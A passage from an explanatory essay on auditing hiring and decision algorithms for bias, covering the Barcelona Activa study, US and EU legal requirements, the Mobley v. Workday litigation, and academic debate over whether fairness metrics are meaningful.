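Relman Colfax could examine Upstart's model because Upstart agreed to give it access. In hiring, several organisations usually each hold part of the evidence. The vendor knows how its software ranks people, the recruiter has the applicants' records, and only the employer knows who got the job. Some evidence may not exist because nobody recorded whom a search left out or why a recruiter skipped someone.

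### Records an auditor needs

The people a system leaves out are easy to forget. Suppose an agency has registered 1,000 men and 1,000 women who could do a certain job. A recruiter searches the agency's database and picks a shortlist from the results.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people on the books | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Appear in the search results | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
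| Reach the shortlist | 40 | 24 | |
| Shortlisted, as a share of the search results | 10% | 12% | 1.20 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of all suitable people | 4% | 2.4% | 0.60 |

Among everyone who could do the job, women are 40 percent less likely than men to reach the shortlist. But an auditor who has only the search results will think women do slightly better.

The auditor also has to follow each person from one stage to the next, in a single record that includes whether they were hired. Separate totals from the vendor, the recruiter and the employer would show how many women passed each stage, but not whether the women who dropped out at the search stage were mostly mothers.

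To find the cause of a gap, the auditor needs to know how the vendor's software works. If older applicants rarely appear in the results, the software may rank them low, or a recruiter may have ticked a box that excludes them. An agency that can't see the ranking method can still test it from outside, much as researchers tested Meta's ads. It can enter pairs of invented profiles that differ only in age, run ordinary searches and compare the results. This would detect a direct effect of age but would probably miss an effect that works through real people's histories, such as a ranking that rewards recent job changes.

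### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

*Applied and Filtered* shows how much of this evidence can be missing in practice. Its author is Gemma Galdón-Clavell of Eticas, an organisation that sells audits, and the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the project. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers in seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
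2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes the decision.

Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person the agency considered for 20 jobs appears 20 times.

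| What an auditor needs | What Barcelona Activa had |
|---|---|
| Search terms and filters for each vacancy | No record |
| People whom the search left out | No record |
| Reasons for choosing or rejecting candidates | No record |
| Final hires | No systematic collection |
| Candidates' skills and work experience | Not in the data |
| Candidates' gender and country of origin | Missing from 24% and 14.5% of records |
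| TalentClue's ranking method and any fairness tests | Confidential |

TalentClue lets analysts filter people by sex and age. Nobody logged the use of these filters, so Galdón-Clavell could not check whether anyone had applied them. The agency does not know whether the platform matches exact words or ranks people with a more elaborate model.

Over the whole period, women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired. That is an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates looked less equal once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours.

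| Share of entries shortlisted | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Two of these ratios are below 0.8, though that benchmark is American. EU and Spanish law prohibit indirect discrimination without setting a number.

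Women also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and such a gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 percent of matched candidates but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. The gender gap in shortlisting was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 13.3 percent of men and 10.4 percent of women.

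Nobody over 55 appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to register older people, analysts and employers may have screened them out, or somebody may have cut the dataset off at that age. Discrimination alone rarely excludes everyone in a group, so a cut-off seems at least as likely.

### How far the Barcelona figures can be trusted

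The data include people's level of education but not their skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare women with equally qualified men. She does not attribute the gaps to the platform, the analysts or the pool of candidates. In her data, analysts shortlisted people with higher education at about 60 percent of the rate for high school graduates, and most people in several of the higher-education categories were women. Part of the gaps may therefore come from employers who avoid overqualified applicants.

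The tests probably overstate statistical significance, because they treat every entry as independent when many entries concern the same person. This matters most for non-binary candidates. Analysts shortlisted 10 of the 285 entries for these candidates (3.51 percent), and the entries could belong to far fewer than 285 people. Galdón-Clavell calls this result indicative only.

Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89 percent, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. This is possible only if many entries fall outside the bands, presumably because the vacancy gave no salary. The 24 percent of records without a gender must be candidates' records, not entries, since men and women each account for more than 240,000 entries.

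The evidence for equality in hiring is weaker than the evidence for the gaps in shortlisting. The difference of 1.7 percentage points in hiring was not statistically significant, but a standard test would have found it significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so there must have been fewer. The agency also has no systematic record of what happened after it sent out a shortlist, and the hires it knows about may not be typical.

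Galdón-Clavell argues, correctly, that the system would have passed an audit limited to the aggregate hiring figures. But an auditor would not have needed all seven stages to find a problem. In 2017 analysts shortlisted about 18 percent of entries, with a gap of 6.5 points between men and women, which implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.7. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9 percent and the gap to 1.3 points, a ratio of roughly 0.87. The agency would therefore have failed a simple comparison of shortlisting rates in 2017 but passed it in 2022.

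If both rates had simply halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points in 2022, so something else changed too. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor fairness continuously, with help from independent evaluators. Eticas would benefit if organisations followed this advice, but the change between 2017 and 2022 is a good reason to monitor continuously, whoever does it.

### What the law requires companies to test

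No law in this table requires an audit as broad as the one in Barcelona.

| | Main requirements for hiring systems | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of the tool | In effect since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, human oversight, monitoring | Due on 2 December 2027 |
| US civil rights law | No routine test, but liability for unjustified disparate impact | In force, but a low priority for federal agencies |
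| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations, human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | Notices, access to information, an opt-out or appeal | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Local Law 144 comes closest to a fairness criterion, because it requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios. The ratios cover sex and race, so they would not show that older applicants were missing. The audit also covers only the tool, not the recruiter who chooses the search terms or the manager who conducts the interviews.

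Few employers have published an audit. *Applied and Filtered* cites 2024 research by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found reports from 5 percent. Of the audits they found, 96 percent reported ratios above 0.8. An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, so a missing report is not always a violation. But an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones. Gerchick and colleagues, who studied 116 public audits in 2025, called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

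The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the state comptroller criticised its enforcement in a December 2025 audit, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Once the postponed duties apply, Article 72 will require the provider, usually the vendor, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The organisation using the system holds much of the relevant data, such as who appeared in the search results and who reached the shortlist, so the monitoring will depend on cooperation between the two.

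The Act may not cover every such system. If TalentClue only looks for the words an analyst types, it may not count as AI under the Act, and Barcelona Activa has no way to tell.

### Federal retreat and state rules in the United States

Under the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group and is not necessary for the job, even if nobody intended the exclusion. Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1991, so federal agencies can't abolish it, but they can decline to enforce it. An April 2025 executive order required them to give these disparate-impact cases low priority, and the EEOC has since moved to withdraw its guidance. In July 2026 the Trump administration also put forward a proposal aimed at state AI laws. It singled out a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump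 administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Colorado's replacement law is narrower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that it applies when software materially influences a decision about a job, a loan, a home or a similar matter. Someone who receives an adverse decision is entitled to an explanation of the software's role and can correct wrong facts about herself, but not a score or a prediction. These rights belong to individuals, and even a full explanation would not show her whether the system rejects her group more often.

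The law could still improve the records that auditors need. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a company has 30 days to send the explanation, and limiting or ranking the candidates counts as influencing a decision. If a search that leaves someone out counts as an adverse decision, the company will have to know whom its searches left out.

Enforcement will probably start gently. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and until 2030 companies will have 60 days to correct most violations. The attorney general's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement does not bind the department, and asked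 for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

California's privacy regulations cover fewer systems. They apply only to businesses that exceed certain size limits or trade heavily in personal data, and only if software substantially replaces human judgment. They don't cover a system if a person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Barcelona Activa's analysts might meet these conditions. Zweifel-Keegan notes that employers don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if their software only assesses ability to do the job and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives employers a reason to test for bias.

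California has separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025. They require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, and they treat bias testing as relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

### Whether a vendor answers for its customers' decisions

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the American company Workday and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplied software.

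In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main federal claims to continue in July 2024 (Lin, 2024). Discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Lin reasoned that employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. If Workday's software rejected applicants on employers' behalf, Workday could be their agent. Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, or that Mobley had adequately alleged intent to discriminate.

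Workday may be more exposed to liability under California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin held that it could be directly liable for its part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) write that applicants in other states can rely on the California statute, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using proxies such as medical leave.

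Workday denies wrongdoing and told reporters that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). That would not answer the claim about proxies, which also include gaps in employment history. But both rulings concern only what the plaintiffs alleged, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

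On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse a class action and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the group there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, and that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged in the lawsuit contain no ages. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

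Workday also points out that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm. People join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look similar even if the features made rejection much more likely for older applicants.

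A better test would compare age groups before and after employers switched a feature on. Suppose a set of employers advanced 12 percent of applicants under 40 and 10 percent of older ones before the switch, and 12 and 8 percent afterwards. The impact ratio would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.67. If nothing else had changed, the feature would have caused that fall, while the original gap would be due to the employers' existing practices. An auditor could check whether the ratio was falling everywhere by looking at employers that never used the feature. The auditor would need applicants' ages, or a proxy such as graduation year, and the dates when each employer changed its settings.

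### Cost, privacy and responsibility

Keeping records at every stage takes staff time and new software. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's officials have published no estimate of what their rules will cost. A small employer would get little for the money, because a firm that hires ten people a year could log every search and interview and still have too few cases to distinguish bias from chance. A vendor or a large public agency can pool many vacancies, which gives it more cases to analyze.

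An auditor can save money by comparing final hires and shortlists first and examining the earlier stages only if a gap appears. The shortlists matter because gaps at different stages can cancel out, leaving equal numbers of hires. This shortcut would still miss people the search left out, so the agency should at least save its searches. It could then rerun a sample to see who was missing.

A file that follows each applicant through every stage and records their sex, ethnicity, age and the reasons for each rejection would do serious harm if it leaked or if recruiters could read it. EU law allows the use of the most sensitive data only under strict conditions, as described earlier. Some people would also prefer not to be in such a file. Galdón-Clavell suggests that fear of discrimination may be one reason so few candidates in Barcelona registered as non-binary. An agency could have a separate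 body hold the group data and return only totals, but this costs more. Logging every search would also put the analysts under closer surveillance.

An audit may also find a gap that nobody accepts responsibility for fixing. A vendor can say recruiters make the decisions, while recruiters can say they never saw the people the software ranked low. In a discrimination case under Colorado's law, the vendor and its customer share liability according to their fault, and the vendor is liable only if the customer used the software as intended. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills. Dividing liability by fault requires evidence of who caused the gap, and that evidence was unavailable in Barcelona.

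Galdón-Clavell recommends that before public agencies buy a system, they require the vendor to provide the documents and data that an audit would need. A vendor has much more reason to agree while it is competing for the contract than after the agency depends on its software.

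## Whether fairness can be a property of an algorithm

Some researchers think that calling an algorithm fair is a category error, because it gives the algorithm a property that things of its kind can't have. In their view, institutions such as courts, employers and welfare offices can be fair or unfair, and a model is only one of the tools they use. Others reply that a model's statistics can still help people find out whether an institution treats them fairly.

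### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the mistake to abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything around it. They name five traps:

- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system. A vendor may promise a court that its risk categories will keep racial disparity below some limit, but the promise can fail if judges follow the categories only some of the time.
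- The portability trap is reusing a method where its assumptions no longer hold. A company might take software that balances errors in hiring and sell it to courts, where a false positive can mean jail instead of an unnecessary interview.
- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal and firing her for poor work is not, although a table of outcomes would show the same dismissal in both cases.
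- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness at every sentencing may come to care less about rehabilitation, which has no score.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. If people miss court because they are poor, paying their bus fares might work better than predicting who won't come.

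The remedy Selbst and colleagues propose is milder than the charge of a category error suggests. They ask developers to define the system to include at least one technical and one social element, such as a risk score and the judges who read it, and to be clear about which parts a fairness guarantee covers. The studies of bail in Kentucky and Wisconsin did something like this. The Wisconsin trial also tested part of the worry about solutionism by comparing judges who saw a score with judges who didn't. It didn't compare the score with other ways of spending the money.

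### Wrongs without a disparity

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further. Narayanan co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the textbook cited at the start, and calls writing it an "exercise in disillusionment". Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still have been jailing people for what they might do, and defendants would still have struggled to understand or challenge their scores. These complaints concern what the state owes any defendant, and comparing groups doesn't answer them.

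The main complaint about machine-learning hiring tools is that they may not work. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders check whether its tools predict job performance. When journalists tested a video-analysis product called Retorio, it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

A useless tool can pass a bias audit. In the original hiring example, 500 of group A's 1,000 applicants were qualified and 200 of group B's. A lottery that picks 30 percent of each group satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. But the same records show that the lottery is useless, because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. The problem is what auditors report. New York City's law, for instance, requires impact ratios but not evidence that the tool predicts anything. Validity is also a statistical question,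 so this part of the argument is a reason to measure more things, not an objection to measurement.

Other parts of the argument are less about numbers. Narayanan thinks it demeans applicants to make them perform for a machine and guess which behaviour will get them through. Employers rarely use such tools to screen psychologists or software engineers, but they do use them to screen shop and call-centre workers. An audit of one tool would miss that pattern because its data leave out people who were never screened with it. People whom a welfare agency wrongly accuses of fraud need a way to appeal, but agencies resist providing one because appeals require staff, and automation was meant to save on staff costs.

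Narayanan also argues that some disputes are political. In 2016 an investigation found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered white residents at more than twice the rate it covered Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan points out that researchers can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer to how much of the gap a retailer should have to close. He would leave that question to democratic politics.

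That seems right about who should decide, but once a public body has decided, it still needs a way to check compliance. The settlement behind Meta's Variance Reduction System set numerical limits for this reason.

### Ideals in an unjust world

Political philosophers distinguish two ways of working out what justice requires. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and tries to bring the real one closer to it. Non-ideal theory starts from an actual complaint, looks for the cause, and asks who should do something about it. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most fairness research is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a world in which groups fare alike, define a metric for the distance from it, and adjust a model to reduce that distance.

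A fairness metric that compares outcomes across groups can miss an injustice. A judge who refuses parole to everybody, whatever is in their files, treats all groups equally but wrongs people in each of them. Such a metric also doesn't account for history. White and Asian students enter American universities at different rates, as do white and Black students. Demographic parity counts both gaps as violations, even though Asian students' higher rate arose despite past discrimination and Black students' lower rate arose largely because of it.

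A metric can also lead to a bad correction. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with admissions data from a computer science graduate programme. The model could not use gender but had to admit men and women at equal rates, so it favoured applicants in subfields that more women choose.

This can hurt women, as an invented example shows. Of 100 female applicants, 60 want to study human-computer interaction and 40 machine learning. Of 100 male applicants, 20 want to study human-computer interaction and 80 machine learning. The programme has 50 places.

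| Admission rate | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 20% | 35% |
| Women, machine learning | 20% | 10% |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 30% | 45% |
| Men, machine learning | 30% | 20% |
| All women | 20% | 25% |
| All men | 30% | 25% |

The overall gap is gone, but men still have a ten-point advantage in each field. Women in machine learning, where they were already scarce, have half the chance of admission they had before. This is a strong argument against that correction but a weaker one against metrics, because anyone who compared admission rates within each field would have seen the problem.

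Fazelpour and Lipton also interpret the impossibility theorems differently from people who take them to mean that fairness is impossible. A lender controls only its own predictions and can't use them to undo every difference that schools, employers and housing have already produced, so it isn't surprising that some disparity remains whatever the lender does.

As Fazelpour and Lipton say, a confusion matrix can't show how much of that difference is the lender's responsibility. They leave that question open and call for a coherent account of when a decision-maker ought to intervene. Until someone provides one, a lender that adopts the non-ideal approach will understand the causes of a gap better without knowing how much of it to repair.

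### Metrics as diagnostics

Fazelpour and Lipton nevertheless call many metrics "useful diagnostics". The textbook takes a similar position. In Narayanan's summary, equal error rates are meaningful, but a metric can at best alert people to a discriminatory system and should never be a constraint that a model has to satisfy. Its chapter *A broader view of discrimination* adds that only a small fraction of the possible remedies are technical. The critics and defenders of metrics therefore disagree less than the phrase "category error" suggests.

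If a metric is a diagnostic test, it matters how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real problems. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives examples of both. Unequal error rates can be a false alarm when risk is distributed differently in two groups, as in the earlier cancer example. Calibration can miss deliberate discrimination. For example, a bank might score applicants only by neighbourhood, giving everyone in the north 0.9 and everyone in the south, where most of group B lives, 0.6. If those are the real repayment rates for both groups in each place, the scores are calibrated. But if the bank lends only to people who score above 0.8, it will refuse all 1,000 applicants from the south, including the 600 who would repay. The bank chose not to use applicants' incomes and credit histories, which might have identified most of those 600.

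### Product, policy and implementation

Bakalar and colleagues describe how their team at Facebook divided questions of fairness into three levels. For a rule against bullying, the division looks roughly like this:

| Level | A typical question | Who can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Should software remove posts without a person looking at them? | Senior managers |
| Policy | Does the rule cover the kinds of abuse that different groups face? | The people who write the rules |
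| Implementation | Do reviewers and models make the intended trade-off for every group? | Engineers and those who manage reviewers |

The team measures only implementation because it believes that statistics can't determine how bad one harm is compared with another, and that a company that imposes a fairness formula on its models makes that judgment without admitting it. If the measurements look fine and people are still worried, the team knows to look at the policy or the product. For example, after IBM reportedly cut its face software's errors in classifying the gender of dark-skinned women almost tenfold, researchers turned to whether software should classify faces at all, even accurately.

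The division assumes that a company can settle its values before it measures anything. Narayanan doubts that organisations work this way, drawing on a 1959 article by Charles Lindblom about how public administrators make decisions. Lindblom argued that people can't rank values such as liberty and security in the abstract, and that they learn what they prefer only by choosing between specific policies. A manager might call a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a missed insult, then change her mind after seeing which insults stay up.

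Bakalar and colleagues describe fairness as a process that teams repeat, which allows for this. The greater risk is that their paper provides equations for implementation but leaves a detailed account of the wider process for later work. A company that copied it could easily measure one level precisely and neglect the other two, even if it meant to address them.

### Choosing by consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel would start from what a decision does to people. Their usual advice is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if that helps, and to treat people with similar risks alike. Suppose 30 percent of men and 15 percent of women with a certain criminal record go on to commit a violent crime, and one in five defendants with that record is a woman. A score that ignores sex will put them all at 27 percent. A court that detains people above 25 percent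 will then jail the women, even though their risk is 15 percent. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women to avoid this kind of error.

They allow exceptions when a decision also affects other people. A bank that sets different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse class may benefit every student in it.

In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show that policies satisfying the popular criteria are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy does better on every goal the decision-maker cares about. A college that obeys such a criterion may get a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had by aiming for diversity and preparation directly. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, criticise the criteria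 from the more general standpoint of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

The result about dominated policies is mathematical, but it depends on a list of goals that people have to choose. Someone who thinks equal error rates matter in themselves will put them on the list, and then a policy that gives them up is no longer better on every goal. Narayanan would presumably want to add a right of appeal, which is hard to count as an outcome. The approach also depends on knowing the real risks, and Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that there is no easy solution when arrest records are biased. They suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias.

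### When a criterion can be a constraint

The textbook's "never" may be too strong. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, set out conditions under which a criterion would describe a fair distribution. Building on earlier work by Corinna Hertweck and colleagues, they argue that demographic parity can be the right measure if three things are true:

- The groups have equal innate potential.
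- Unjust circumstances, such as worse schools, caused the present difference between them.
- The decision benefits whoever receives it.

A job interview may meet the last condition if all the applicants are reasonably qualified, but medical treatment with severe side effects does not. If one group has more disease because it can't get affordable, nutritious food, treating all groups at the same rate would deny that group's members care they need. Equalized odds is easier to justify when the records are accurate and the groups' base rates are equal, but the model makes more mistakes about one group.

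Forcing a model to satisfy a fairness criterion may not produce the fair result, even when the criterion describes that result. Weerts and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If an employer's managers mark every member of group B down by five points, lowering the cutoff for B by five points corrects the error exactly.

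Suppose a disease affects 100 of every 1,000 people in each group but often causes no symptoms in group A. Doctors can identify 90 of those 100 people in group B but only 50 in group A. To treat group A at the same rate as group B, they would have to pick 40 more people in A without evidence about which ones are ill. On average, about two of the 40 would have the disease, and the other 38 would suffer the side effects without benefit.

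Demographic parity describes the fair result in both examples, but only the employer can reach it by moving a threshold. A constraint can therefore be justified, provided someone knows how the bias arose and roughly how large it is for each person. Few organisations could show that they meet this empirical condition. Whether a circumstance such as a bad school is unjust, and whether an employer should make up for it, are moral questions that more data won't settle.

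### A model's gap in an unknown system

Narayanan describes the relationship between a model's statistics and real outcomes as "nebulous" at best. How nebulous it is varies by system. When software rejects applicants without human review, for example, the model's rejection rate is the actual rejection rate.

When staff can override the model, an auditor who knows little about them can still calculate limits. Say a tool wrongly flags a share s of the harmless people in a group, and staff override no more than a share x of its recommendations about them, in either direction. By the earlier formula for overrides, the final share of harmless people who suffer the harsh decision lies between

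s × (1 − x) and s + (1 − s) × x

Suppose the tool flags 20 percent of harmless people in group A and 40 percent in group B, and staff override at most 10 percent of the flags and 10 percent of the non-flags among harmless people in each group. The final rate is then between 18 and 28 percent for A and between 36 and 46 percent for B, so the gap is at least eight percentage points, whichever decisions staff override. It can disappear only if the override limit is at least one in six. If the tool instead flags 20 percent of harmless people in both groups, the final rates could still differ by up to ten points. When overrides are rare, a large gap in the tool's flag rates is therefore good evidence of a gap in outcomes, but equal flag rates are poor evidence that outcomes are equal.

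Judges in the Wisconsin trial departed from the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of cases. At a court like that, even a 20-point gap in the tool would not prove a gap in the judges' decisions. The dispute over whether a metric is worth having is therefore partly about how often people follow the model, which an institution can check in its own records.

### Whether bias audits delay reform

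Narayanan calls a fairness correction to a hiring tool "a bandage for a bandage", because the tool already distracts employers from not knowing how to choose good staff. Vendors have used audits in their marketing. Fazelpour and Lipton quote the hiring company pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. The people involved can then declare the problem solved and move on, which Selbst and colleagues describe with a borrowed term, "rhetorical closure".

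This shows that companies benefit from audits, but not that they would otherwise have faced tougher demands, such as having to prove that their products work. Narayanan grants that the effect on deeper reform is hard to test and is unsure whether the push for fairness makes things worse or just fails to help. He also credits the fairness movement with some successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

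Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check doesn't fully fit either account. Testing for bias helped end the project rather than protect it, because the results were poor. But the city then went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

A researcher could compare places that adopted audit laws at different times and count how many later passed laws on validity or appeals. But there are few audit laws, and legislators who pass one are probably keener on reform to begin with. Without better evidence, it is reasonable to suspect either that audits delay reform or that they help bring it about.

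### Compared with what?

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues write in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) that algorithms can make decisions more equitable in the right circumstances but can also entrench disparities. A model that falls well short of an ideal may still be an improvement on the people it replaces.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. Investigators can rerun a model with one detail changed and examine its training data and the target its developers chose. The résumé-screening audit described earlier tested each language model on more than 24,000 pairs of applications, far more than any manager would read.

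Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system. But this advantage depends on access and records, as Kleinberg and his co-authors recognised when they called for regulation to secure both. In Barcelona, the recruitment platform's ranking method was confidential and nobody had saved the analysts' searches, so investigators were hardly better off than if they had been questioning a manager.

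Algorithms may also make better decisions than people. Narayanan cites another study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. The simulated policy cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, and it could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The gains might be smaller in a real court, because judges would still make the final decision.

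Comparing a model with a judge leaves out the option of detaining far fewer people. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, a court shouldn't use risk scores to detain people even if the scores are equally accurate for every group. A different survey could lead to a different answer, but comparing error rates doesn't address how much risk justifies detention.

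A welfare office may have a similar choice between helping more people and predicting more accurately who needs help. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good. Suppose a city has €1 million for grants of €1,000 each. Spending €200,000 of it on a model would reduce the number of grants from 1,000 to 800.

| | Without a model | With a model |
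|---|---|---|
| Grants the city can afford | 1,000 | 800 |
| People in serious need who get one, if 20% of applicants are in need and half the model's picks are right | 200 | 400 |
| People in serious need who get one, if 80% of applicants are in need and 90% of the model's picks are right | 800 | 720 |

Without a model, the city picks applicants at random. If few applicants are in serious need, using the model doubles the number of needy applicants the city reaches, but if most are, the city does better to spend the money on grants instead of the model. The city could find out which situation it is in by surveying its applicants, but not by checking whether the model's error rates are equal.
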